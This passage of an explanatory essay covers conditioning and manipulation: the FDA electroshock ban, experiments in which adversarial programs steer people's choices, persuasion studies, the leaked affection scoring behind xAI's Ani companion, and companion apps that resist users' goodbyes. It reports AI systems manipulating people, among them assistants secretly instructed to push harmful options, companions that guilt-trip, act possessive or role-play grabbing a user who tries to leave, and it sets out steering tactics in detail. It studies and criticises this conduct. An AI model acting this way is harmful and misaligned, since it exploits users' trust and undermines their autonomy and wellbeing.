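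The ban covered shock devices only when they were used for self-injury and aggression. Practitioners could still use similar devices for other purposes, such as helping people quit smoking. This distinction is sound, because a smoker can weigh the pain against the benefit and take the electrodes off, while many of the centre's residents cannot make their own treatment decisions. But it led a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, to strike down the ban by two votes to one in *Judge Rotenberg Educational Center, Inc. v. United States Food and Drug Administration* (2021). Federal law forbids the FDA to regulate the practice of medicine, and the majority held that the FDA had done so by banning a device for one purpose while allowing it for others.

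The judges did not decide whether the shocks were safe, or whether anyone could consent to them on a resident's behalf. RAPS's *Appeals court overturns FDA's ban of electric shock* reports that the majority accepted that the FDA could have refused to approve the device in the first place, and noted that Massachusetts already supervised its use closely. Chief Judge Sri Srinivasan dissented, finding it perfectly reasonable for the FDA to ban only the dangerous uses. The full court declined to rehear the case in December 2021.

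Congress then changed the law through the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act of 2022, which lets the FDA ban a device for one intended use without banning it for others. The centre won a separate case in Massachusetts, where the state had tried to end a consent decree, a court-approved settlement that limits the state's power over the centre. A judge refused in 2018, finding no professional consensus against the shocks, and the state's highest court upheld the refusal in September 2023. The FDA points out that all the evidence in that case dated from 2016 or earlier, so the court could not consider the profession's 2022 vote.

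In March 2024 the FDA proposed the ban again. It estimated that about 50 people had treatment plans that included or allowed shock, as RAPS reported in *FDA tries again to ban electroshock devices*. The proposal would still let researchers study the devices with special permission. Comments closed that May, and the FDA has since repeatedly pushed back its target date for a decision. ANCOR's *Capitol Correspondence* (2024), a newsletter for disability service providers, gave September 2025 as the earliest date. By the spring of 2026 the target was May 2026. Filter's *White House Releases Long-Overdue Federal Rulemaking Agenda* then reported a new target of November 2026 and quoted the agency as saying it would issue the rule "if" it again found the risk unreasonable.

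November has passed, and the FDA does not appear to have issued a final rule, so the shocks remain lawful for residents whose plans a court has approved. A final rule would end the shocks, but it would not stop a programme from making residents earn other things, such as lunch, because withholding a meal does not require a device that the FDA could ban.

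## Experiments in which a machine sets people's rewards

A nurse at Patton or a therapist holding a toy train decides from moment to moment whether to hand over the reward. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) gave that job to a computer program. They recruited players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and offered them rewards of one cent each. No one's meals depended on the result, but the experiment isolated, as the hospital studies could not, how far the timing of rewards can change people's behaviour when the total on offer stays the same.

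### Two squares and fifty rewards

On each of 100 turns, the player picks one of two squares on a screen. A smiley face means the choice earned a cent, and a sad face means it earned nothing. Before each turn, the program assigns a reward to one square, both or neither, and the player finds out only about the square they picked.

The researchers name one square as the target, and the program has to get the player to choose it as often as possible. Over the whole game, the program must assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so neither is better overall. This rule prevents it from rewarding every choice of the target and never rewarding the other square.

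To build the program, the researchers started with records of 484 people who had played the game without anyone adapting the rewards to them. They trained a recurrent neural network, a type that keeps a running memory of past events, to predict each person's next choice from earlier choices and rewards. This network stood in for a human player, because training on real people would have taken far too long. A second network, the "adversary", trained against it for hundreds of thousands of steps and scored a point whenever the imitation player chose the target.

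Then 157 new people played. The imitation network kept track of each person's choices and rewards, and the adversary used that record to place the next reward. On average, these players chose the target 70% of the time.

A shortened game with invented predictions shows how this can happen. The game has eight turns and three rewards for each square, and the target is on the left.

| Turn | Predicted chance of left | Left pays? | Right pays? | Player picks | Player sees |
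|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Yes | No | Left | Smiley face |
| 2 | 70% | Yes | No | Left | Smiley face |
| 3 | 85% | No | Yes | Left | Sad face |
| 4 | 75% | No | Yes | Left | Sad face |
| 5 | 55% | No | No | Right | Sad face |
| 6 | 65% | Yes | No | Left | Smiley face |
| 7 | 80% | No | Yes | Left | Sad face |
| 8 | 70% | No | No | Left | Sad face |

The player has tried left seven times and won three times, and has tried right once and won nothing. Each square carried a reward on three turns, but the right square did so only when the program predicted that the player would choose left. Preferring left is therefore a reasonable response to the results the player has seen. Someone who had picked the rewarded square every time would have won six cents instead of three.

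In simulated games, the adversary often began by rewarding the target square on every turn. Once the player had settled on it, the adversary moved to intermittent rewards, which kept the player there and saved some of the 25 rewards for later. If the player tried the other square, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often. Some simulated players tended to try the other square once, get nothing and go straight back. The adversary placed a reward on that square just after these players had left it.

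These tactics depended on a good model of the player. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a running estimate of what each option is worth. That adversary drew the model imitating human players to the target only 58.1% of the time, and the adversary trained on human records drew Q-learning to it only 55.2% of the time. Chatbot companies have records of far more than 484 people, although conversation is much harder to predict than a choice between two squares.

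### Mistakes and trust

In a second experiment, the program controlled only the order of the turns, not any rewards. People had to press the space bar when they saw one shape, such as an orange circle, and hold back when they saw another, such as a blue triangle. Nine-tenths of the 350 turns called for a press. The program had no information about the particular person playing. It put more of the "hold back" turns late in the task, when people were more likely to make mistakes, but spread them out because a cluster would have made people more careful.

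The 139 people who got this order made an average of 11.7 mistakes in 350 turns, compared with 9.5 for people who got a random order. The effect is small, and it isn't conditioning, because the consequences of people's actions didn't change. But it suggests that a program can exploit tiredness or habit without offering people anything.

The third experiment was a ten-round trust game. In each round, a human investor received 20 units of money and could send some to a trustee, played by the program. The experimenters tripled whatever the investor sent, and the trustee then chose how much to return. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one trustee to make as much money as possible and another to make the two players' total earnings equal.

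The selfish trustee returned a lot in the early rounds, which encouraged people to invest more, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than the fair trustee. The fair trustee left a smaller gap between the players' earnings than either the selfish trustee or one that repaid random amounts. If someone invested 10 units, the fair trustee received 30 and returned about a third, leaving both players with 20.

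The fair trustee also had to steer people. If an investor sends fewer than five units, the trustee ends the round with less than the investor even if it returns nothing, so it has to encourage larger investments before it can balance the totals. It too made generous repayments early on for this reason, and an investor in the second round might have had trouble telling which trustee they faced. An equal split is better for investors than being exploited, but they had not agreed to either goal.

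### Who won the choice engineering competition

Dezfouli and colleagues took the two-square game from a contest that Dan and Loewenstein (2019) had announced the year before in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*. The contest compared two ways of influencing people. "Choice architects" rely on psychological rules of thumb, such as the strong effect of first impressions. "Choice engineers" use a mathematical model that predicts each choice to search for the rewards that should shift those choices most.

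Entrants could compete in two tracks, which the organisers planned to judge separately. In the static track, they submitted a fixed list of rewards that every player would get. There are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ such lists, which is the square of the number of ways to choose 25 turns out of 100. In the dynamic track, they submitted a program that could respond to each player's choices, as the adversary did.

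Two papers published in 2025 seem to disagree about the result. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, 2025) reports that choice engineering was the most successful approach. According to Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025), the best schedule came from CATIE, and it beat schedules based on Q-learning and on intuition. CATIE is a model that combines several habits, such as repeating the last choice and occasionally trying something else. But Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) report in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* that their own entry, based on a psychological hunch, beat all the others.

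The disagreement almost certainly arises because the competition had two tracks, static and dynamic. *Behind RaCaS*, an account by one of the entry's designers, says that the team's best static schedule drew about 64% of choices to the target. The winner of the static track, which was based on a mathematical model, did slightly better, but the difference was not significant. The team's dynamic program, RaCaS (Regularity as Carrot and Stick), was based on psychological insight and reached 69.8%, more than any other entry in either track.

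This doesn't show which approach is better in general, because RaCaS could respond to each player and the CATIE schedule could not. Comparing their scores therefore doesn't separate the effect of the theory from the advantage of adapting. The 2020 adversary is a fairer comparison, since it also adapted to each player but relied on a fitted model. It scored 70%. The players were different, so the comparison isn't exact, but neither approach is clearly ahead. Adapting to the player seems to help, though a fixed list had already produced most of the effect without it.

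### A pattern that players could follow

The idea for RaCaS came from watching colleagues test the team's static schedules. They kept saying things like "I think I've figured out the logic". The designers suspected that people enjoy finding a pattern, apart from the money, and would stay with an option to see whether the pattern held.

RaCaS first rewarded every second choice of the target, then every third, fourth and fifth, and shortened the gaps again towards the end. If the player chose the other square, the pattern paused until they returned to the target. After ten unrewarded choices in a row, the program returned to an easier version of the pattern. It placed rewards on the other square when the target was due to give one, or saved them for the last few turns.

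The 262 people who played against RaCaS chose the target about twice as often as the other square. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues interpret this as evidence that people value regularity, though they acknowledge that they cannot separate the appeal of a pattern from a sense of control or a dislike of risk. They may be right about regularity, but the program also hid the other square's rewards, much as the adversary had done without aiming for a neat pattern, and this could explain much of the preference. A version that hid those rewards equally well but rewarded choices of the target irregularly would help separate the effect of regularity from the effect of hiding rewards.

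The steering left RaCaS players with fewer rewards than they could have won. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly won 28 on average, while the rest won 24.6, a difference of about three cents. But RaCaS players as a whole won about 25, which is also what they could have expected if the program had placed the rewards at random.

### Finding a steering schedule in the records

Checking the totals would not reveal any of these schedules, because each square gets its 25 rewards. In *Attractor Inversion* (2026), George, Iyer and colleagues proposed looking for signs of steering in the player's behaviour. They fitted neural networks with only four internal units to people's choices in the two-square game and the space-bar task. Networks this small are simple enough for researchers to work out where a person's preference would settle if the same thing kept happening.

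When a choice kept earning nothing, people's preference for it in ordinary games settled at −0.24 on a log-odds scale, a slight lean away from the option. Under the adversary, it settled at +1.11, which corresponds to choosing the option about 75% of the time. People now seemed inclined to stay with a square that had stopped earning rewards, when they would normally have drifted away from it.

George and colleagues suggest that an auditor could calculate this number for each user of a real system and flag anyone who moves outside the normal range. They also found that people's behaviour before any steering predicted fairly well how susceptible they would be (correlation −0.60). About 36% of people resisted, and they tended to have started with almost no preference between the options.

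This is a promising way to audit a simple system in which users choose repeatedly between the same few options. It would be much harder to apply to a commercial chatbot. The auditor would need the company's records and a sample of people using the system without steering, which would not exist if the company had always steered its users. Preferences also change for good reasons. Someone who uses a feature more because it has improved could look like someone the company has manipulated, whereas in the laboratory the researchers know that the two squares are equal. A company could also use the test of susceptibility to choose whom to steer.

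### Steering with words

A chatbot can also influence a decision by what it tells people about the options. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested this with 233 people. Some considered purchases, such as a fitness tracker, and others personal problems, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Each scenario offered one good option and three harmful ones. People rated all four, discussed them for at least ten turns with an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and rated them again.

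One version of the assistant tried to help. Another had secret instructions to promote a particular harmful option, and a third had the same instructions and a list of manipulation tactics.

| Assistant | Switched to a harmful option: purchases | Switched to a harmful option: personal problems |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden goal and list of tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

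The paper's abstract gives 35.8% for the helpful assistant on purchases, which doesn't match its detailed results, but the difference between the assistants is large with either figure. The list of tactics did not increase harmful switches. Most people rated the manipulative assistants as helpful, although 28.9% of those who discussed purchases with the third version mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked.

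The setting probably made people easier to sway. They were answering a question someone else had written about imaginary products without brand names, so they had little information apart from the assistant's advice and risked little by taking it. That may also be why so many switched to a harmful option after talking to the helpful assistant.

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, used a cleaner test, in which one of two virtual index funds was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund reduced the share of people who made the right choice by almost 30 percentage points. It was just as influential when the researchers presented it as a bank's chatbot and disclosed the bank's interest. Disclosing a conflict of interest may therefore protect people less than one would hope.

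People have different defences against steering by words and steering by rewards. A shopper can check a false claim about a fitness tracker against a review. A player in the game with two squares receives only true information, since every smiley face is worth a cent, and can find the hidden rewards only by giving up turns on the square that seems to pay. A real chatbot could combine the two methods. In Sabour's experiment, nearly half of the tactics that the third assistant used on personal problems were attempts to make the person feel good, which might work as rewards. But the experiment measured what people preferred at the end of a conversation, and did not test whether they repeated whatever had earned them a compliment.

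### What a one-cent reward can test

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes manipulation, which gets around a person's ability to reason, from coercion, which forcibly restricts their choices. By that standard, all these experiments concern manipulation. The people clicking on squares did not know that anyone wanted anything, whereas the men in START knew exactly what the staff wanted and what they would lose by refusing. The people clicking could also close the browser with less than a dollar at stake. The experiments also fall outside the working definition of coercive conditioning, because the program controlled nothing that the participants needed or were owed.

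Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people on questions of health, finance and public policy, and measured changes in belief and small commitments of money. They deliberately kept the stakes low, arguing that causing participants real harm would be indefensible and that slight harm to each person could add up to a great deal across a society. That possible total is a good reason to take small effects seriously, but it doesn't make them coercive. For example, a program could cost a million people three cents each, or $30,000 in total, without coercing any of them.

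A 70% preference when one cent is at stake is also no basis for predicting what people would do for something they badly needed. Higher stakes might make them more careful, so that they tested the other option often enough to find its rewards, or might make them afraid to test it at all, because a wrong guess would mean losing a meal. Finding out would require depriving people of something important, as the hospitals did, and no ethics committee should allow that.

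Adding a third button to the game with two squares could still be a cheap way to test whether people are free to leave. The button would end the game and pay the player the average winnings. At Anna, most women stopped working once the goods were free, while the five children in Rajaraman's study mostly chose to keep practising. Researchers could see which group the players resembled, then train an adversary to stop them from pressing the button.

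## Ani, a chatbot character that scores its users

In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, added animated companions to its chatbot, Grok. The best known is Ani, a blonde, anime-style 22-year-old who talks aloud and flirts. At the launch, Desmarais (2025) reported that Ani would strip to underwear on command. Unlike the people in the two-square game, Ani's users know they are being scored. They can watch a gauge of her affection rise and fall, and companies that sell photo and video apps publish guides to raising it.

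### Leaked rules and fan guides

One of these guides, CyberLink's *Complete Guide to Ani*, describes a five-level affection score that runs from −10 to +15. That range is probably wrong. cyoungberg's *Grok Companion Extracted Params*, a file of settings from the Grok app posted on the code-sharing site GitHub, shows a meter that runs from 0 to 100. The guides seem to give the possible change after a single message as the range of the total score. Perfect Corp, another app company, tells users that creative dialogue can earn them up to 15 points at a time and that mistakes can lose them up to 10.

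The file is an unofficial leak, but other sources support parts of it. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website exposed the instructions for Ani and other characters. A separately published copy of Ani's instructions, *xAI Ani System Prompt*, matches the file's description of Ani almost word for word. It also contains an instruction to answer "in a happy, curious voice", which the file assigns to scores from 6 to 35. A Chinese translation on the same page has the instruction for the next higher range of scores. This is good evidence that the score changed Ani's instructions.

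The point values have weaker support. CyberLink gives the same values for the first stage of the relationship, but may have taken them from the same leak. The file lists only characters available at launch, so it probably shows an early version of the rules.

Other common claims about Ani are partly right:

- **Coldness.** The instructions tell Ani to be "cold and distant" with rude users, whatever their score. A score of 5 or less produces a sad voice, not a cold one.
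- **Outfits.** The file locks a change of outfit until level 3, which takes 200 experience points. The meter stops at 100, so these must be a separate count, and the file does not explain how users earn them. The claim that lingerie unlocks at level 5 comes from guides such as Tech Dev Notes' *Ani*.
- **Sexual content.** Above 75 points, Ani's instructions add that the character is open to sexual topics. But the main instructions, which apply at every score, already tell Ani to be explicit and to take the initiative. Sexual talk was therefore probably never securely locked.
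- **Absence.** Perfect Corp warns that long gaps between chats cost points. Nothing in the file takes points away for staying away.

### What earns points

A language model awards the points. The app sends it the conversation in a separate request, with instructions to imagine being Ani and grade the latest exchange. The app has three sets of grading rules, one each for a new acquaintance, a growing interest and an intimate relationship.

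| What the user does | New acquaintance | Growing interest | Intimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greets Ani | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Makes ordinary conversation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Is creative, kind and curious about Ani | +3 to +6 | +4 to +7 | +3 to +4 |
| Asks about Ani's life and personality | +1 to +3 | +2 to +4 | +2 to +4 |
| Talks about their own life, hardships or dreams | +1 to +3 | +2 to +4 | +1 to +2 |
| Tries to be funny | No rule | +2 to +4 | +2 to +4 |
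| Pays a creative compliment | No rule | +5 to +10 | No rule |
| Makes a light romantic comment | +5 to +10 | +6 to +12 | +2 to +4 |
| Makes a sexual compliment | No specific rule | No specific rule | +5 to +10 |
| Is inappropriate for the stage | −5 to −10 | −8 to −14 | No rule |
| Is rude or unpleasant | −3 to −8 | −4 to −10 | −3 to −10 |
| Repeats themselves | No rule | −1 to −3 | No rule |
| Asks Ani to perform an action | 0 | 0 | 0 |

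The model has to judge qualities such as sincerity, so the same compliment could earn six points one evening and ten the next. In the first stage, any romantic comment, however unconvincing, earns more points than even the most painful personal disclosure.

Suppose a user starts an evening with 24 points. The awards below are invented but stay within the ranges in the file. In this example, the second set of rules takes over above 35 points, which is an assumption because the file doesn't give a threshold.

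| The user's message | Rule | Points | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A greeting | Greeting | +1 | 25 |
| A question about Ani's taste in music | Interest in Ani's life | +2 | 27 |
| An admission that a job interview went badly | Personal sharing | +3 | 30 |
| A remark that Ani is the best part of the day | Romantic comment | +8 | 38 |
| A request to spin round | Action | 0 | 38 |
| The same remark again | Repetition | −2 | 36 |
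| An insult about being a stupid program | Rudeness | −9 | 27 |
| A kind apology | Kindness | +4 | 31 |

The romantic remark moves the user into the next band, and Ani's voice becomes soft and light-hearted. The insult drops the user back to the lower band, which restores the happy, curious voice. This conflicts with the main instructions, which call for coldness in one place and shouted expletives in another. The user still ends seven points higher than they started.

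### A token economy of affection

Ani's scoring has most of the parts of the token economies at Anna and Patton. The target behaviours are compliments, curiosity about Ani, jokes, confidences and eventually sexual talk. Points serve as tokens, and deductions for rudeness or repetition serve as fines. The back-up reinforcers are a warmer voice, new outfits and sexual attention. Users unlock these rewards by reaching a points threshold, without spending any points. This makes the scheme closer to START's levels than to Patton's system, in which patients spent a token on lunch.

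Changing the rules between stages is a form of shaping. A greeting earns a point at first and later earns nothing. Romantic comments earn the most points in the middle stage, and sexual comments earn the most in the last. Between 61 and 75 points, Ani's instructions also call for "better compliments and more attention". The sequence would reward users for moving toward sexual conversation, but it does not prove that anyone at xAI set out to condition them, because human courtship often follows a similar course.

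It is less certain whether the points control anything users care about. The reviewer in Tom's Guide's *I tried Grok's new companion feature* found that Ani replied with lavish affection to both enthusiastic and listless messages. When the reviewer ignored the flirting, Ani eventually went along with any subject, including whether to spend $5,000 on clown shoes. If that is typical, users get affection whatever they do, and the score controls only the extras. But this was one short test by someone who disliked the product, and a user who had spent weeks reaching the top band might notice a drop much more.

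Ani's rules reward users for revealing hardships, which is more troubling than rewarding them for compliments. xAI trains its models on conversations unless users opt out or use a private mode. Users may not realise this, whereas a patient at Anna who mopped a floor for a token knew what the hospital was getting.

### Tests with teenage accounts

The most thorough outside test is the *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media and technology for families. Between November 2025 and January 2026, its testers used Grok through accounts for 13- to 17-year-olds, some with a false age in the app. They rated the overall risk to teenagers unacceptable.

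The testers confirmed that companions had relationship levels, which rose when a user spent time talking and did things the companion "likes". Keeping up a streak unlocked clothing. A streak normally counts consecutive days of use, so it rewards coming back however the user behaves. The app also sent notifications inviting users to continue conversations, including sexual ones. Unlike ward tokens, these notifications can reach people who have already put the phone down.

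The companions were possessive and compared themselves with the user's real friends. This fits Ani's leaked instructions, which describe an extremely jealous girlfriend who is in a codependent relationship and expects "undivided adoration". When test accounts sent messages about worrying feelings, the companions offered more companionship and did not suggest talking to a parent or counsellor, and one immediately agreed to talk all night.

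Teenagers who gave their real age in the app could use only one companion, a red panda called Good Rudi. Those who lied about their age could also use the adult companions, and Grok's website did not ask for an age. In long conversations, even Good Rudi began answering in the adult companions' voices and with sexual content.

This is strong evidence about what a teenager could encounter. Common Sense Media also concludes that the features are designed to create dependency, which is plausible. The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* gives some support for the motive, reporting that Musk promoted a measure called "user active seconds" in meeting after meeting. But the testers examined the product and did not follow real teenagers to see whether any became dependent.

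### xAI's response and the feature in late 2026

xAI has offered little public defence of the design. It did not respond when The New York Times' *Elon Musk gambles on sexualised AI companions* asked about the chatbots and their safeguards. Musk has said that companions will help people strengthen their real-world relationships, and predicted in August 2025 that they would raise the birth rate. He called the prediction counter-intuitive, and the article cites no evidence for it. According to CyberLink, xAI did temporarily switch off Ani's outfit changes after concern about how provocative they were.

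xAI then added Valentine, a male companion whose romance meter also unlocks outfits, according to Tech Dev Notes. *Grok Companion Mode 2026 Update* (2026), a post on an anonymous review blog, reports that companions reached Android phones in March 2026. In June, *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think* (Bell, 2026) covered a report that "not safe for work" uses made up well over half of Grok's traffic. That figure covers all of Grok, so it does not show how many people use Ani.

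The company now calls itself SpaceXSI. The one-sentence summary of Grok published with its *Terms of Service* (2026), last updated on 12 October, mentions voice chat, images, video and search but not companions, though a summary that short could easily leave them out. It is unclear whether Ani still scores users by the rules in the leaked file.

### A game, or affection with conditions

For most adults, Ani is probably a game. Players of dating simulations have long earned a character's affection by choosing the right lines, and they enjoy it partly because the character can turn them down. An adult who chooses Ani can read the rules in a fan guide, ignore the score and still use the rest of Grok. The Tom's Guide reviewer left after a short time and lost nothing. Withholding the character's lingerie until level 5 doesn't put users below the baseline, because they were never entitled to it.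 On this reading, the scheme is no more coercive than offering extra game time for folding towels.

The other reading concerns someone who relies on Ani for comfort, like the lonely users in Shen and colleagues' study. Such a person may come close to needing warm replies, and the scheme makes that warmth depend on the user being attentive, original and eventually sexual. Closing the app is physically easy, but it means giving up the relationship. A user who is worn out and repeats the same complaint every night is the most likely to need kindness, but loses points under the second set of rules.

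This second reading describes a real risk, but the evidence that Ani is coercive in this way is weak. The penalty for repetition is only one to three points, and Ani's affection may not depend much on the score in practice. The jealousy and the notifications look more worrying than the score, because they pressure users whatever their score is. The case that Ani is coercive is stronger for teenagers, who did not have to pass any real age check and are less able to recognise possessiveness in a partner as a bad sign. xAI could address much of the objection by letting the score unlock clothes and games while keeping Ani's ordinary warmth the same for everyone.

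There is almost no evidence about Ani's users. None of these accounts shows how many people rely on Ani, whether points make them flirt or confide more, or what happens to them when the score falls. Alex, a writer on the same anonymous blog, reports spending 140 hours with Ani over 90 days and reaching level 5. Alex singles out a moment unrelated to levels as the one that gets people hooked. Ani had asked, by name, about a dog that Alex had mentioned eleven days earlier.

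An experiment could show whether memory matters more than points, which one anecdote from an anonymous blog cannot establish. xAI could hide the meter from a random half of consenting adult users, keep Ani's instructions the same for both halves, and compare how often each half returned and what they talked about. A third group could keep the meter but receive points at random, as some patients at Patton received tokens they had not earned. xAI already measures the seconds people spend in the app, but it would also need to ask them about sleep, loneliness and time with friends.

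## Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Ani's points reward what users say during a conversation, but several other companion apps pressure users who try to end one. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) takes its title from one such reply in a study by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues. De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that the team studied goodbyes because they clearly signal that the user wants to leave. Across three apps, nearly a quarter of the real users in the study said goodbye before leaving, and users were more likely to do so after a long conversation.

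### What six apps replied

The researchers tested PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish. They exchanged four messages with a chatbot, sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times on each app. Two of the researchers then sorted the 1,200 replies by hand and agreed almost every time.

On five of the apps, 37.4% of replies contained at least one manipulative tactic. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. None of the 200 replies from Flourish, a mental health and wellbeing app, contained any. If Flourish is included, the overall rate is 31%.

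Flourish shows that a companion app can let people go, but it doesn't explain why the others don't. The researchers don't establish whether the replies that resist a goodbye come from developers' instructions or from the way companies train their models. Some may come from the characters, since the researchers talked to randomly picked popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, and some users like a clingy character. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) found in *Playing Games with My Heart* that another app, Linky, has a category for possessive and obsessive characters.

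The table sets the six tactics beside the results of two later experiments, which tested five of them.

| Reply to a goodbye | Example | Share of manipulative replies | Further messages the user sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | A wish for a peaceful day | – | 0.23 | 46 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.93 | 70 |
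| Pressure to answer | "You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 1.46 | 60 |
| Fear of missing out | A promise to say "one more thing" | 16% | 3.60 | 43 |
| Restraint | A role-played grab of the user's arm | 13% | 1.59 | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carrying on with the conversation | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies combined tactics. They are percentages of the manipulative replies only. Emotional neglect appeared in about 8% of all replies from the five apps.

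### One more thing

The three experiments had 3,458 participants in total, more than the 3,300 given in the paper's abstract. In the main one, 1,161 American adults talked for 15 minutes to Jessie, a chatbot the researchers built on OpenAI's GPT-4 to sound like a companion app. Each person then sent a prewritten farewell and received, at random, either an ordinary goodbye or one of five manipulative replies. They could leave at once by pressing a button and confirming, or keep talking for up to ten minutes. The researchers paid a bonus for any extra time but did not mention it beforehand, so it could not have been anyone's reason for staying.

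All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the ordinary goodbye did. The promise of "one more thing" worked best, and it produced the widely quoted figure of up to 14 times more messages. The multiple is so large because hardly anyone writes again after an ordinary goodbye. People sent between three and four extra messages and stayed for 98 seconds instead of 16. Even if the effect never wore off, 82 extra seconds every night would add up to about eight hours a year.

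The comparison also has a weakness, because the ordinary goodbye closed the conversation, while most of the manipulative replies asked a question or invited one. A friendly "What are you doing tonight?" might also have drawn an answer. The experiment included no reply of that kind, so it is hard to say how much of the effect came from manipulation and how much from the habit of answering when spoken to.

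A second experiment, with 1,160 people, tested only the promise of one more thing. The promise worked as well after 5 minutes of conversation as after 15, so it doesn't depend on much of a relationship. It made people more curious, but they didn't expect to enjoy the conversation more. Among those who had talked for 15 minutes, curiosity averaged 68 out of 100 after the promise and 52 after an ordinary goodbye, while expected enjoyment averaged 57 and 58 respectively.

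In the main experiment too, enjoyment did not explain why people stayed, and neither did guilt. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the promise. Anger helped explain why people wrote more after each of the five replies, but it did not keep them in the conversation longer, which suggests that angry participants sent a quick rebuke and left. One participant told Jessie, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

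Politeness may also be an important reason people keep talking after they say goodbye. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued after the goodbye, and found polite replies in 43% of them and negative ones in 15%. Three-quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving. Some reassured the chatbot, and one offered to come back after eight in the evening. The questionnaire covered anger, curiosity, guilt and enjoyment but not politeness, so the statistical analysis could not test its effect.

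### What it costs the company

In the last experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange on an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it, criticise it to others or think its maker deserved a lawsuit. Replies that pleaded or role-played physically holding the user back did badly on every measure. When the app role-played grabbing the user's arm, intention to quit was 74 out of 100, compared with 46 for a neutral goodbye, and willingness to criticise the app was 67, compared with 35.

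People rated the promise of one more thing as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but they were not measurably more likely to want to quit. A company that tested these replies on its users and kept whichever held them longest would therefore probably end up with the one that provokes the fewest complaints. But these were stated intentions about a made-up app, and people often keep using products they say they would drop.

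HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), an announcement of a talk by De Freitas, reports that people are less likely to keep chatting out of curiosity when they perceive an intent to manipulate them. Knowing about the tactic may therefore weaken its effect, although disclosure made no difference in the index fund experiment.

### Punishing a goodbye

Token economies and Ani's points reward people for doing something, whereas the replies in De Freitas's study respond to a user's attempt to leave. If an unpleasant plea follows each goodbye and the user says goodbye less often as a result, the plea is a punishment. If the pleading stops when the user agrees to stay, staying is negatively reinforced. The promise of one more thing relies on positive reinforcement, because a user who stays receives the secret or the selfie.

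Nobody has shown that users of these apps learn in this way. Each participant said goodbye only once, so the experiments measured an immediate reaction to a sentence. Conditioning would show up over weeks as a change in how people end their conversations, and that change might not suit the company. The plea comes after the goodbye, so users who dislike it may learn to close the app without saying goodbye. Promises of "one more thing" could also become less effective if what follows is always dull. If it is occasionally good, the promises may remain effective much longer, just as occasional tokens keep people working after the tokens stop.

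A chatbot also has less power than a therapist to stop someone from leaving. The therapist who leads Maya back to her picture cards can physically keep her at the table until she finishes, whereas a chatbot can describe grabbing someone's arm but can't do it.

### Leaving for good

In November 2025, Rauh's team tested five popular companion apps, Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi, by telling a character on each that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Most of the replies expressed sadness or asked for an explanation. Nomi's reply included "I value our friendship and would miss you deeply". The team sent the message only once per app, so the results don't show how often the apps respond this way.

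Rauh and colleagues also found obstacles unrelated to feelings. Four of the five apps, all except Nomi, made it unclear how to cancel a subscription. Replika, Linky and Paradot gave users virtual money for opening the app each day, and Linky and Paradot also gave it for turning on notifications. Users can end up with a small balance that they can spend only by coming back. Someone who feels no guilt about leaving Linky may still be paying for it next month because they could not work out how to cancel.

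*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* quotes a plea that Character.AI showed in the account settings when users tried to delete their accounts. The message usefully warned them that they would lose their characters, chats and posts, but it also listed "the love that we shared". One user found this manipulative and worried about children who would read it.

That study gives the best available picture of people who want to quit and can't. Shen and colleagues analysed 334 posts and comments on Reddit by people who described their own use of chatbots as addictive. Of these, 197 mentioned symptoms:

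- 109 described constant preoccupation with the chatbot.
- 63 described conflict with work, study or other parts of life.
- 45 described failed attempts to cut down.
- 38 described distress when they could not use it.

One user kept deleting the app and downloading it again. Doing anything other than chatting made this user's chest hurt, and only chatting relieved the stress. If that account is accurate, each return to the app brought relief, which is a strong form of negative reinforcement even if the chatbot never pleads with the user to stay.

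Deleting the app or otherwise breaking the habit was the remedy people tried most. Of the 28 who rated it, 13 said it helped and 15 said it did not. All four people with a companion-type attachment who rated spending more time with real people found it helpful, but none of the three who tried it after becoming absorbed in fictional role-play did. These numbers are far too small for firm advice, but the difference makes sense, since friends can replace an AI companion more easily than they can replace a fictional world.

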